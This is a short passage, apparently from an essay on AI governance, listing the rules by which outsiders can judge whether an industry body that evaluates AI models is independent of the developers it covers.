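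Until then, outsiders have to judge a body by its rules. They should look for funding that a member can't withdraw after a bad result, a voting majority with no stake in any developer, and published reasons for every decision about which models to cover. A developer harmed by a decision should be able to appeal to someone outside the industry. It would be even more convincing if the body failed a founding developer's model and published the result, and the developer then delayed the release.
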